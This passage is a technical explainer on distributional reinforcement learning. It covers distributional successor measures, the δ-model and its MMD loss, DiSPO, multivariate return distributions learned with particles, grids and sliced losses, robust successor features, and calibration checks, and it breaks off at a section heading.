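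In world 1, a run that starts in L spends 100% of its time there. The equation therefore implies that a run from the start state spends 10% of its time in that state and the other 90% entirely in L or entirely in R, each with probability ½. The Bellman equation for the ordinary successor measure would average these two outcomes, but this one keeps both with their probabilities, just as the distributional Bellman equation for returns keeps the possibility of a fall in the prediction made one step earlier.

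Repeating the update leads to the correct answer from any initial guess, as long as the state space is bounded and closed. The proof uses a Wasserstein distance at two levels. The inner distance compares two runs, and is the least average distance that time must be moved to turn one run's occupancy into the other's. The outer distance compares two distributions over runs, and is the least average inner distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If L and R are one metre apart, the inner distance between the two kinds of run in world 1 is 0.9 metres. From the start state, the outer distance between the two worlds' distributional successor measures is about 0.37 metres, although their successor measures are identical.

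As with return distributions, an update multiplies the largest error over all states by at most γ. Here, this is because two guesses assign the same share, 1 − γ, to the current state, so they can differ only in how they assign the remaining γ.

The limit can be complicated even in a simple environment. Wiltzer and colleagues simulated an environment with three states, where the agent jumps to each state with equal probability at every step and γ is 0.5. Each way of dividing time among the three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where a corner means spending all the time in one state. According to the Bellman equation, the point for a run lies halfway between the current state's corner and the point for the rest of the run. The possible points form a Sierpiński triangle, a fractal with holes at every scale, and a computer can only approximate a distribution over them.

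### Why not calculate it from the successor measure?

The two worlds have the same successor measure from the start state, but not from L. A run that starts in L spends all its time there in world 1, and on average 55% of it in world 2. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the successor measures from all the states together determine the distributional successor measure. If Ψ is the matrix of these shares, with one row per starting state, the matrix of one-step transition probabilities is

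$$P=\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(I-(1-\gamma)\Psi^{-1}\right)$$

where I is the identity matrix. Anyone who knows P can simulate as many runs as they like and record the occupancy of each.

In principle, Ψ determines P, but small errors in Ψ can become large errors in P. In world 2, for example, every transition between the states L and R has a probability of 50%. Suppose a learner estimates that runs from L spend 60% of their time in L instead of 55%, and gets the shares for runs from R exactly right. The formula then gives a probability of 70% for staying in L and 67% for staying in R. An error of 5 percentage points in L's row of Ψ has caused errors of 20 points in L's row of P and 17 points in R's. The calculation is also infeasible in large environments, so Wiltzer and colleagues learn the distribution over occupancies directly.

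### A set of generative models

Their method, the δ-model, is a set of m generative networks. Each network is built like a geometric horizon model but represents one way a run might go instead of the average over all runs. For world 1, two networks are enough, one that generates L and one that generates R (apart from the start state's 10%).

Each of the m networks has probability 1/m. The T-shaped maze would need six networks, one for turning back, three for going right and two for going left. To predict the returns for a new reward function, one generates states from each network, averages the reward over them and multiplies by 1/(1 − γ). This yields m equally likely returns, the same format that quantile methods such as QR-DQN use. Like those methods, it represents rare events poorly. With 51 networks, each represents about 2% of the runs, so a disaster that happens in one run out of 200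 would probably not get its own network.

The training loss has to compare the whole set of networks with a whole set of targets. If each network were trained alone on the usual targets for a geometric horizon model, it would learn the ordinary successor measure, leaving m near-copies of the average.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Wiltzer and colleagues use a loss based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions that a computer can estimate from samples alone. It requires a kernel κ, a function that scores how similar two samples are. For distributions p and q, the squared distance is

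$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(X,Y)]$$

where X and X′ are independent samples from p, and Y and Y′ are independent samples from q. The first two terms measure how similar samples are within each distribution, and the last measures how similar they are across the two. If p and q are equal, all three averages are the same and the distance is 0. For a suitable kernel, called characteristic, the distance is 0 only in that case.

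For example, suppose the kernel is 1 if two states are the same and 0 otherwise. One distribution gives L or R with equal chance, and the other always gives L. Two samples from the first match half the time, two from the second always match, and samples from different distributions match half the time. The squared MMD is therefore 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Between a distribution that always gives L and one that always gives R, it is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0 = 2.

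The δ-model uses this distance twice. At the lower level, a state kernel compares states, and the resulting MMD measures how different two networks are. At the upper level, a model kernel converts that difference into a similarity between the networks θ and θ′:

$$k(\theta,\theta')=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\mathrm{MMD}^2(\theta,\theta')/\sigma^2}}$$

The constant σ sets how different two networks must be before they count as dissimilar. The loss is the squared MMD, under this model kernel, between the set of networks and the set of targets.

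World 1 shows why two levels are needed. Suppose the two targets are "always L" and "always R", ignoring the start state, and σ is 1. The similarity between the two targets is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. Averaged over all pairs of targets, including each target with itself, the similarity is (1 + 0.577)/2 ≈ 0.789. Now compare two candidate pairs of networks:

- Both networks generate L and R with equal chance. They are identical, so their average similarity to each other is 1. Their similarity to either target is 1/√1.5 ≈ 0.816. The loss is 1 + 0.789 − 2 × 0.816 ≈ 0.16.
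- One network always generates L and the other always generates R. All three averages are 0.789, so the loss is 0.

An ordinary MMD on the pooled states would be 0 for both candidates, because the generated states are half L and half R either way.

The networks learn from one observed run at a time. When the coin sends the agent to L, every target describes a future in L, and the update pulls all the networks towards it. The term for similarity within the set pushes the networks apart, so they don't all end up in the same place. The targets enter the loss only through their average similarity to the networks, so observations of L and R combine into the correct mixture over many updates. The Wasserstein distance lacks this property, which is why it fails with sampled targets. The δ-model has the property only approximately, because it estimates the lower-level distances from a limited number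 of generated states.

### Making the training stable

With γ = 0.95 and one observed step per target, the model itself generates 95% of the target. Wiltzer and colleagues found that this slows learning dramatically, so they use several observed steps per target. An update for a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ goes as follows:

1. Generate 32 future states from s₀ with each network.
2. For each network, build a target of 32 states. Each of these is sₖ with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, for k from 0 to n − 1. With the remaining probability, γⁿ, a slowly changing copy of the network generates the state, starting from sₙ.
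3. Calculate the MMD between every two networks, every two targets, and every network and target.
4. Adjust the networks to reduce the upper-level MMD between the networks and the targets.

With n = 5, the generated share of the target falls from 95% to 77%. In tests with n from 1 to 10 on a simulated pendulum, accuracy improved up to about n = 5, and the benefit was less clear beyond that. Longer horizons would need longer sequences, since at γ = 0.99 it takes 22 observed steps to reduce the generated share to 80%.

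Using sequences requires all n steps to come from the policy whose future the model is predicting, whereas Temporal Difference Flows can use another policy's data.

The kernels also have to change during training. The loss is little use for training if σ is much larger than the typical difference between networks, because all pairs then look alike, or if it is much smaller, because all pairs then look equally different. No fixed value works throughout because the networks keep changing, so Wiltzer and colleagues reset σ² at every update to the median of the squared distances they have just calculated.

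They train a second network to transform states before the state kernel compares them. This network is trained to maximize the loss, so it amplifies differences between predictions and targets that the generative networks have yet to correct. It is invertible, so different states remain different after the transformation and the kernel stays characteristic. On the pendulum, this adversarial kernel nearly halved the error of the predicted return distributions.

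Accuracy also improved with more networks, up to 51, the largest number tested. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of networks. With 51 networks and 32 samples each, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 pairs of a network and a target, and each pair requires 32 × 32 = 1,024 comparisons of states. A single update therefore takes about 2.7 million comparisons for each starting state, and the pendulum model trained for 3 million updates.

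### Experiments with a windy grid and a pendulum

Wiltzer and colleagues tested the δ-model in two simulations. In Windy Gridworld, a point moves around a square while a random wind blows it towards the corner of whichever quarter it is in. Under a policy that moves it at random, a point starting in the centre can therefore end up in any of the four corners, where it tends to stay. This is much like world 1, but with four states instead of two. In the other simulation, Pendulum, a motor swings a rod around a pivot.

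The δ-model for Windy Gridworld had four networks. After training, they generated clearly different futures, and their average resembled the successor measure. For comparison, Wiltzer and colleagues trained an ensemble of geometric horizon models with the same architecture, but without the upper-level loss that couples the networks. Those models all predicted nearly the same average over all corners.

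The ensemble and a δ-model both consist of several networks, but their networks disagree for different reasons. Disagreement in the ensemble reflects epistemic uncertainty and should shrink as the data grow. The networks of a δ-model differ because runs differ, which is aleatoric uncertainty, so more data should not remove these differences.

The experiments on new rewards used reward functions that had played no part in training. For the pendulum there were four:

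- the standard reward for balancing upright with little speed and effort
- a penalty for entering a certain range of angles, as if there were an obstacle there
- a penalty for pointing to the right
- a reward for rotating in one direction only

Wiltzer and colleagues compared the predicted return distributions with Monte Carlo estimates, which are the returns of many real rollouts. Their measure was the Cramér distance, the one that the convergence proof for C51-style bins relies on. The δ-model had a much smaller error than three alternatives:

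| Method | How it predicts the return distribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| δ-model | One return from each network | Smallest error |
| Ensemble of geometric horizon models | One expected return from each model | Similar to the spike |
| Spike at the true mean | All probability on the average Monte Carlo return | Similar to the ensemble |
| Rollouts of a one-step model | Returns of simulated runs | Did not give reasonable distributions |

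It makes sense that the ensemble does about as well as the spike. If all its members predict nearly the same successor measure, they also predict nearly the same expected return.

The poor result for rollouts is less conclusive. In principle, simulating many runs with an accurate one-step model gives the right distribution for any reward, including a random one. Wiltzer and colleagues attribute the failure to errors that accumulate over the simulated steps. But γ was 0.95, so the effective horizon was only 20 steps, and a pendulum is a simple system. Their one-step model reused the architecture and loss of the δ-model, which controls the comparison but may not be the best way to build a simulator. They also write that the distributional successor measure is not prone to accumulating model error. This is true when the model is in use, but errors can still build up during training, as with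 geometric horizon models.

### When the mean and the CVaR disagree

One experiment used the δ-model to compare two policies in Windy Gridworld under two new reward functions. The model ranked the policies by average return and by CVaR at 40%, which is the average of the worst 40% of returns. Under one of the reward functions, called Lopsided Checkerboard, the first policy has the higher average return but the second has the higher CVaR. Monte Carlo estimates confirmed that the model's rankings were correct by both criteria for both reward functions.

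A variation on the two worlds shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose L gives a reward of 1, R gives 0, and the agent can choose between two policies. The committed policy goes to L and stays there with probability 0.55, and otherwise goes to R and stays there. The switching policy picks L or R independently at each step, with equal probability. The committed policy has an average return of 0.55 × 9 = 4.95, against 4.5 for the switching policy. But 45% of the committed policy's runs return 0, so its CVaR at 40% is 0, compared with about 3.5 for the switching policy.

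A method based on the ordinary successor measure computes only the averages, 4.95 and 4.5, so it would choose the committed policy whatever the user's attitude to risk. An ordinary distributional agent could detect the difference in risk, but only for the reward function it was trained on. Wiltzer and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no other method could rank policies by both criteria on new rewards. Rollouts of a good enough simulator could also do this, so the claim is about what works in practice. It rests on the comparison with their one-step model.

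The experiments are also small. The state is a position in a square in one simulation and the motion of a single rod in the other. The policy choice involved one pair of policies and two reward functions, for four rankings in total. Windy Gridworld has four corners and the model had four networks, so it suited the method unusually well. A robot in a real warehouse faces far more kinds of future than the model has networks, and some of the most important kinds are rare. The experiments don't show how the method would divide a few dozen networks among those futures.

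### From judging a policy to finding one

Like the successor measure, the distributional version describes one fixed policy. It can show that a policy is too risky for a new task, but it doesn't provide a better one. *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents DiSPO, a related method developed at the same time, which aims to find good actions for new rewards.

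DiSPO describes each state by a list of numbers, its features, and learns the distribution of the features' discounted sums, called outcomes, over all the runs that a dataset makes possible. A second model learns which action leads towards a given outcome. Both models are diffusion networks. For a new task, DiSPO fits the reward as a weighted sum of the features, searches for the outcome with the highest total reward among those that the data make reasonably likely, and takes the action that the second model outputs for it.

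DiSPO treats the predicted outcomes as options the agent can choose from, so its theory assumes that the environment is deterministic. If the agent's choices cause all the variation, it can pick the outcome it likes best. In world 1, however, the coin determines the outcome. DiSPO would aim for the outcome worth 9, but no action makes the coin land on L, and half of the runs would still return 0. The agent would therefore be overconfident, although a cautious user could use the same distribution to see the risk of a bad outcome.

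Zhu and colleagues compared DiSPO with six other methods on 12 tasks involving a simulated ant in mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen and a one-legged hopper. DiSPO had or tied for the highest average return on nine tasks. In the two medium-sized mazes it scored 631 and 624, while the runners-up scored 418 and 397. On the task of hopping forward it scored 566, while a method that learns a one-step model scored 982. The actions in the ant data were noisy, so the method tolerates some randomness. The tests measured the agent's returns, but not how accurate its predicted distributions were.

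### Newer generators and better guarantees

The δ-model used generative adversarial networks, which flow matching clearly outperformed in the tests in *Temporal Difference Flows*. But most of the newer models still predict the average over runs. *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (Uhrich, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a network to produce a future state in a single pass, whereas flows need many small steps. The network performed about as well as flows in four physics simulations and needed a fraction of the computation for sampling. Saving computation would be useful for a set of 51 networks, but this model learns the expected occupancy.

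One version of it separates several futures. It takes an extra input representing the intention behind the behaviour in the data, which the system infers from consecutive steps. This can separate a careful driver's runs from a reckless driver's, but it isn't designed to separate the careful driver's lucky runs from the unlucky ones, so it doesn't estimate the risk of a given policy.

The mathematics has progressed further. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) treats the shares of time as a vector with one entry per state. Its method fixes a grid of possible occupancies in advance and learns their probabilities, much as C51 does for returns, rather than adjusting the occupancies themselves. When the transition probabilities are known, repeated updates provably converge to a single answer, and a fine enough grid makes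 that answer as close to the true distribution as desired. In environments with three states, the method closely matched both the distribution of occupancies and the return distributions for two new reward functions.

However, a grid quickly becomes too large. Halving its spacing for a vector with d entries takes about 2ᵈ times as many points, which is 8 times as many for three entries and about 1,000 times as many for ten. Sets of equally weighted outcomes, like those of the δ-model, work much better for vectors with many entries. For a version that uses known transition probabilities, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of outcomes, regardless of the number of entries.

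But there is no proof that such a set converges when it learns from single observed steps, because the MMD loss can have several local minima. In small random environments with two tracked quantities, the learned outcomes tended to cluster or get stuck in unlikely places, and adding more of them helped little. On the pendulum, by contrast, the δ-model kept improving up to 51 networks. Rare outcomes would need hundreds of networks, and it is unknown whether the model would keep improving up to that number.

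## Tracking several outcomes jointly to judge new tasks

Predicting how a run divides its time among all states takes a lot of work, and the robot's users may only care about a few totals. A warehouse manager might care about the minutes a route saves and the damage it does. Minutes saved and damage done are both cumulants, signals that are added up along a run. If every reward the manager might choose later is a weighted sum of these two signals, a model only has to learn how probable each pair of totals is.

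### Cumulants and successor features

Let cᵢ(Sₖ) be the amount of cumulant i at step k. Its discounted total over one run is

$$G_i=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k c_i(S_k)$$

Researchers call the averages of these totals successor features. They generalise the successor representation, whose cumulants are visits to single states. An agent can learn successor features from single steps, as it learns expected returns, but it needs no reward function.

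Suppose the manager then chooses the reward r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_d c_d, where d is the number of cumulants. The return of a run is

$$Z=\sum_k\gamma^k\sum_i w_i\,c_i(S_k)=\sum_i w_i\sum_k\gamma^k c_i(S_k)=\sum_i w_i G_i$$

Averaging both sides of the equation gives the expected return from the successor features. The equation also holds for each individual run, so the joint distribution of the totals determines the whole return distribution. Each possible set of totals is summed using the new weights, and the resulting return keeps that set's probability. This works even if a cumulant is random in a given state, because the model learns the totals that occurred. The distributional successor measure, by contrast, requires rewards that depend only on the state.

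The predictions are exact only if the new reward is a weighted sum of the tracked outcomes. Suppose the warehouse introduces a fine equal to the square of the damage at each step. Ignoring discounting, two knocks that each do 1 unit of damage lead to fines of 1 + 1 = 2, while one knock that does 2 units leads to a fine of 4, although the total damage is the same. Predicting the fines exactly would require tracking squared damage as well. If it wasn't tracked, one can use the weighted sum that best fits the new reward. If that sum differs from the reward by at most 0.1 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return of any run is wrong by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

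*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) notes that the values and policies obtained from a set of cumulants depend only on which rewards can be written as weighted sums of those cumulants. Tracking the sum and the difference of minutes and damage is therefore as good as tracking minutes and damage separately.

### Why separate distributions are not enough

Suppose the robot has two routes. On route X, it takes a rough shortcut half the time, which saves 10 minutes and causes 10 units of damage. On route Y, it saves 10 minutes half the time and causes 10 units of damage the other half.

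| | Route X | Route Y |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved and damage | (10, 10) or (0, 0) | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Minutes saved | 10 or 0 | 10 or 0 |
| Damage | 10 or 0 | 10 or 0 |
| Minutes minus damage | always 0 | 10 or −10 |
| Minutes minus twice the damage | −10 or 0 | 10 or −20 |

The separate distributions of minutes and damage are identical for the two routes. But if the reward is minutes minus damage, route X always returns 0 and route Y returns 10 or −10. The variance of a difference shows what is missing:

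$$\mathrm{Var}(G_1-G_2)=\mathrm{Var}(G_1)+\mathrm{Var}(G_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_1,G_2)$$

Both variances are 25. The covariance is 25 on route X and −25 on route Y, so the variance of the return is 0 or 100. Someone who had only the separate distributions and assumed independence would predict returns of −10, 0 or 10 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which is wrong for both routes.

An agent that only compares averages doesn't need the joint distribution, because the average of a weighted sum depends only on the separate averages. Both routes have an expected return of 0. *Momba* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, derives its agent's values from the averages of the learned distributions. It accordingly found almost no difference in performance between learning each component's distribution separately and learning the distribution of their weighted sum. The joint distribution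 is worth learning when risk matters, or when combinations of outcomes do, such as a delivery that is both late and damaged.

### Moving particles

The totals follow the same recursion as a single return, with a list of numbers in place of one:

$$G(s)\overset{D}{=}c(s)+\gamma\,G(S')$$

Repeated updates converge for a fixed policy, but the number of possible totals soon becomes too large to store. One remedy is to keep m equally likely sets of totals per state, called particles. Finding the m particles that best fit an updated distribution is a hard problem, much like clustering, and there may be several equally good answers. Wiltzer and colleagues avoid it by drawing the new particles at random. If the transition probabilities are known, an update for state s goes as follows:

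1. Draw m next states according to their probabilities.
2. For each one, pick one of its current particles at random.
3. Multiply the particle's totals by γ and add the cumulants of s.

With γ = 0.9, a step that saves 1 minute turns a next-state particle of (10, 20) into (10, 18).

Each update adds a sampling error, but it also shrinks the errors from earlier updates. Wiltzer and colleagues measure the error with a version of the maximum mean discrepancy. At γ = 0.9, their analysis multiplies older errors by √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per update, so the accumulated error is at most about 19.5 times the error of one update. With high probability, the final error is at most proportional to

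$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\;c_{\max}}{(1-\sqrt{\gamma})(1-\gamma)\sqrt{m}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where c_max is the largest amount of any cumulant per step. With 1,000 particles and γ = 0.9, it takes 66 updates to get there. Going from two cumulants to eight doubles the bound, and using four times as many particles makes up for it.

This guarantee doesn't cover learning from single observed steps.

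### Why a grid needs negative probabilities

The alternative is to learn a probability for each total on a fixed grid. This provably converges if the transition probabilities are known, but when the agent learns from single steps, the standard proof fails with two or more cumulants.

The proof relies on the fact that C51's projection gives the same result whether one mixes two targets before or after projecting them. An agent that learns from single steps can only mix them afterwards. It finds the ramp dry on one crossing and wet on another, projects each target separately, and averages them through many small adjustments.

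With two or more cumulants, the best fit to a target can require a negative weight at some grid point. Suppose the best weight at one point is −0.1 for the dry target and 0.3 for the wet one, and the wet target needs no negative weights anywhere. The best weight at that point for an equal mixture of the targets is 0.1, which is a valid probability. But if each projection has to produce valid probabilities, the −0.1 becomes 0, and the small adjustments average out to 0.15 instead of 0.1.

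Wiltzer and colleagues fix this by allowing negative weights during learning, as long as the weights add up to 1, which makes the result a signed measure. Projecting and mixing can then be done in either order again, and Wiltzer and colleagues proved that learning from single steps converges with probability 1. Afterwards, one more projection turns the weights into ordinary probabilities. At γ = 0.9, this raises the error bound by only about 5%.

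The repair doesn't make the grid smaller. With four cumulants, a grid of 10,000 points has only 10 values per cumulant. Its error bound is about 50 times larger than with one cumulant, while the bound for particles only doubles.

In small random environments with two cumulants, adding particles helped little, but adding grid points sharply improved the grid's predicted return distributions for new weighted sums of the cumulants. With three cumulants, the grid could still predict better than the particles, but it needed many more points, even though Wiltzer and colleagues placed them at random to avoid the computation a regular grid requires. Two cumulants are enough for some important uses, such as tracking reward and safety.

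### Comparing distributions one direction at a time

*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) keeps the particles but changes the training loss. A random set of weights, called a direction, turns each predicted and target particle's totals into a single number. The loss measures the distance between the two resulting distributions and averages it over many directions. In effect, this trains the model to predict return distributions for random reward functions.

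Projecting the outcomes of routes X and Y onto minutes alone or damage alone gives the same distribution for both routes. Projecting them onto the direction (0.71, −0.71) shows a difference, because the result is always 0 for X and about 7.1 or −7.1 for Y. If two joint distributions have the same projected distribution in every direction, they are identical.

Slicing also saves computation. Computing an exact Wasserstein distance between two sets of n particles with several cumulants can take time proportional to n³ log n. Slicing only sorts the particles along each direction, which takes time proportional to n log n per direction. For 200 particles and 100 directions, that is about 400 times less work. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) also avoids the full Wasserstein distance because it is intractable, and instead uses kernels to evaluate a policy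 from data that a different policy produced.

Debes and Tuytelaars proved that the Bellman update remains a contraction under the sliced distance if all cumulants share one discount factor. The choice of one-dimensional distance still matters, because the Wasserstein distance gives misleading gradients when each target comes from a single sampled next state. The robot in an earlier example would learn from such gradients that it never falls. The squared Cramér distance avoids this problem, even when averaged over random directions.

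They also tried using only the direction in which the two distributions differ most. This approach has a convergence guarantee for more general updates, which may discount each cumulant differently or mix cumulants. However, the direction depends on the sampled target, so the gradients are again misleading. Debes and Tuytelaars leave open whether any practical loss can have both this wider guarantee and correct gradients.

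Their experiments confirm that the flaw reduces accuracy. In one, an agent moved along a chain of states with a 10% chance per step of being sent back to the start, and the cumulants counted visits to each state. When the learner used one sampled next state per update, the Wasserstein losses and those based on the most different direction became much less accurate. When it calculated targets from the known probabilities of all next states, these differences largely disappeared. In mazes that the agent saw as images, the sliced Cramér loss was about as accurate as the ordinary maximum mean discrepancy.

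On Atari games with rewards split into components, agents trained with a sliced Wasserstein loss scored very well, even though the loss produced poor distributions in the other tests. Debes and Tuytelaars recommend the sliced Cramér loss as the default.

### Combinations rarer than one particle

Like the networks of the δ-model, m equally likely particles cannot represent an event with a probability below 1/m, whatever the training loss. With 128 particles, a disaster with a probability of 0.5% is assigned either 0% or at least 0.78%. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) adds a second model to get past this limit. This model learns the direction in which the probability density of the totals rises most steeply, at many levels of added noise. It can then generate as many sample totals as the user wants by starting from noise and following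 these directions.

In a test where a disaster had a 0.5% chance of occurring, this model's estimate was far better than those of methods with 128 particles. But the model blurs sharp values and works less well when peaks are far apart relative to their width. The method therefore reports its particles instead when the gap between clusters is more than six times the largest spread within a cluster. This rule would probably apply to a ramp that returns exactly 12 or exactly −28, so the limit of 1/m would return. On simulated walking and running tasks, the method's average returns were similar to those of competing methods.

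### DiSPO: choosing among the outcomes in a dataset

All these methods describe the totals of a policy chosen in advance. DiSPO (Zhu et al., 2024) instead chooses among the totals that a dataset of past behaviour shows to be reachable. Its outcome model generates possible totals from a state, and its action model outputs an action for reaching the chosen totals.

The outcome model and the action model both learn from single steps in the dataset, without rewards. For a step from s to s′, the outcome model generates totals G′ that could follow from s′. The target is then φ(s) + γG′, where φ(s) is the list of cumulants in s. The outcome model learns to generate this target from s, and the action model learns to output the recorded action given s and the target.

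G′ may come from a different run than the step to s′, so DiSPO can combine parts of several runs. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a robot arm and a dataset in which every run completed only one half of a two-part task. DiSPO completed both parts in 49%, 40% and 66% of attempts on the three tasks. Two methods that cannot combine runs, RaMP and Decision Transformer, never succeeded.

For a new task, DiSPO needs a small sample of states with their rewards. It finds the weights w by linear regression, then looks for

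$$G^*=\arg\max_G\; w\cdot G\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(G\mid s)\ge\varepsilon$$

The threshold ε sets how likely the chosen totals must be. The features are random wave-like functions of the state, because weighted sums of many such functions can approximate a wide range of rewards.

The six other methods in Zhu and colleagues' comparison were three based on successor features (USFA, FB and RaMP), two that learn a simulator of single steps (MOPO and COMBO), and one that learns to reach goals (GC-IQL). These are the average returns for each group of tasks:

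| Method | Six maze tasks | Two kitchen tasks | Four hopper tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiSPO | 514 | 44.5 | 641 |
| USFA | 356 | 5 | 545 |
| FB | 308 | 4.5 | 529 |
| RaMP | 287 | 0 | 399 |
| MOPO | 274 | 4 | 661 |
| COMBO | 405 | 5.5 | 612 |
| GC-IQL | 399 | – | – |

DiSPO clearly leads in the mazes and the kitchen. On the hopper, MOPO has a slightly higher average, mostly because it scored 596 at hopping backward and DiSPO scored 367. The comparison with GC-IQL is less informative because Zhu and colleagues trained it on goals from only half of the state space to show how much such methods depend on having seen the right goals.

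Goals also can't express every preference. In another maze, the reward specified which of two paths the ant should take to the same goal. DiSPO scored 139 and 142 for the two paths, about the same as COMBO, while GC-IQL scored 72 and 83.

### When good outcomes depend on luck

DiSPO's selection rule assumes a deterministic environment. Zhu and colleagues proved that DiSPO finds an optimal policy in such an environment if it has finitely many states and actions and the dataset contains every possible step.

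But suppose the robots in the dataset took the corridor half of the time, for a return of 10, and a ramp the other half, for a return of 12 or −28 with equal chance. The ramp's average return is −8. The outcome model correctly gives 12 a probability of 25%. If ε is below that, the rule picks 12 as the best outcome, and the action model outputs the ramp, the only action that led to 12. The rule would make the same choice if the ramp always returned 12.

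Raising ε does not solve the problem, because the probability of an outcome depends on both luck and how often the robots that collected the data chose each action. Suppose the robots took a safe ramp on 10% of runs and got a return of 12 each time they did. A return of 12 then has a probability of 10%. It would have the same probability if they had always taken a dangerous ramp that succeeded once in ten runs. A threshold that excludes the outcome of the dangerous ramp would therefore also exclude that of the safe one.

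Separating luck from choice requires predicting the totals for each action under a specific policy, as Debes and Tuytelaars do, and comparing whole distributions. DiSPO worked despite the noisy actions in the ant data, but the agent can correct such small disturbances on the next step, which makes them a much milder problem than a fall that ends the run.

### New rewards, new policies and new dynamics

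After training, the manager can change the weights of the tracked cumulants, or the attitude to risk, without further learning. The rest of the prediction depends on the policy and on how the environment responds to actions, and changing either generally requires new learning.

If the penalty for damage doubles, the joint distribution shows how the current policy will do, but not whether a slower one would do better. One solution is to learn successor features for several policies in advance. For a new reward, the agent scores every action under every policy and takes the one with the highest score. Generalised policy improvement, as this is called, does at least as well on average as the best stored policy, if the scores are accurate. The agent can also combine policies, for example by driving fast in the aisles and carefully on ramps. The guarantee covers only expected returns, so the resulting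 policy could still be riskier.

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the remaining loss into three parts, which arise when the stored policies all suit rewards unlike the new one, when the new reward is not a weighted sum of the features, and when the learned successor features are inaccurate. Universal successor features avoid the need for stored policies. The network takes the reward weights as input and predicts the successor features of the best policy for those weights, which is a harder task for the network. In a small grid world with four rooms, Di Ventura and colleagues found that the methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in where the errors came from.

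Changed dynamics are harder to handle. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) studied forward-backward representations, the networks that supply a policy for any reward, trained on data from environments with different layouts, winds or other hidden properties. If a door is on the left in some layouts and on the right in others, the model averages the two futures, and the resulting policy can be wrong for both.

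To solve this, they add a second network that infers the hidden properties from a short record of steps in the new environment. This raised returns on new tasks by up to a factor of two. The agent needs those few steps in the new environment, but no rewards or retraining there.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, describe the dynamics with weights too. For example, a floor on which the robot moves as intended 80% of the time is an equal mix of one where it does so 65% of the time and one where it does so 95% of the time. For a given policy, the network predicts a table τ of numbers, and the value of an action is

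$$Q=p^{\top}\tau\,w$$

where p holds the weights for the dynamics and w those for the reward.

Predicting the next step this way is easy, but long-run results don't mix so simply. The chance of ten correct moves in a row is 11% on the 80% floor, while the average of the chances on the other two floors is 31%. Therefore, if the network has computed τ for one set of dynamics and the user inserts the weights of another, the formula uses the new dynamics only for the first step and the old ones after that. The network can also take the new dynamics as an input, but then it has to generalise to dynamics it has never seen.

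Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using the wrong τ, but it quickly becomes weak. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the new dynamics move 5% of the probability from one next state to another. The bound is then 9, even though returns can only lie between −10 and 10.

The test environment was a grid of 3 by 4 squares with a good exit worth 1, a bad exit worth −1, a penalty for every step and a chance of slipping sideways. Training used four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty, and testing used 620 combinations within the same range. The baseline, USFA, trained on the same four combinations but had no input for the dynamics. One restricted version of the new method was exposed only to changes in the step penalty, and another only to changes in slipperiness.

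| Method | States with the best action | Average error in values |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Trained with varying slipperiness only | 91.3% | 0.263 |
| Trained with varying step cost only | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| USFA | 86.7% | 0.131 |

The full method was best on both measures, the accuracy of its values and the quality of its choices. The version trained only on varying slipperiness had the least accurate values but ranked second on choices, because errors in values don't change the choice as long as the best action still ranks first.

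In this test, Nikulski and colleagues gave the agent the true weights for both the reward and the dynamics, which a robot in a new warehouse would have to estimate. In a separate experiment, the agent estimated them from its first steps and adapted quickly in all the new grids they tried. The method also assumes that a weighted sum of known features describes the dynamics, which may not hold for a real robot arm. It predicts only expected returns, so it could show that a more slippery floor lowers the average return, but not how much more often the robot will fall.

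## Checking predicted distributions against real outcomes

A training loss measures how well a predicted distribution fits its targets. With bootstrapping, the model itself produces most of each target, so it can reach a low loss while predicting the wrong distribution. To check the predictions, one has to run the policy and compare them with the real outcomes.

A predicted distribution is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. A tenth of the real returns should fall below the predicted 10% quantile, half below the 50% quantile, and so on. With a simulator, one can test this for a single state and action:

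1. Freeze the policy and save the state of the simulator.
2. Restart from the saved state, take the action, follow the policy to the end and record the return.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh randomness.
4. For each predicted quantile, count the share of recorded returns below it.

Suppose 1,000 runs of the warehouse robot give this result:

| Quantile level | Predicted return | Recorded returns below it |
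|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 2% |
| 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 14 | 98% |

The predicted distribution has the right centre but is too wide. It implied that 20% of the runs would end outside the range from 6 to 14, but only 4% did.

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends plotting the observed shares against the stated levels. This plot, called the reliability curve, is a straight diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated. An equivalent check is to find the predicted probability of an outcome at or below each real one. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a calibrated model, but would bunch in the middle for the robot above.

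If the distribution has jumps, the share of returns below a quantile may not equal the quantile's level. Only 5% of the ramp's returns are below its 10% quantile of 12, but the quantile is correct because the other 95% are exactly 12. The measured share also has sampling error. For the 10% quantile, its standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.7 points with 2,000.

### Calibrated on average, useless for a choice

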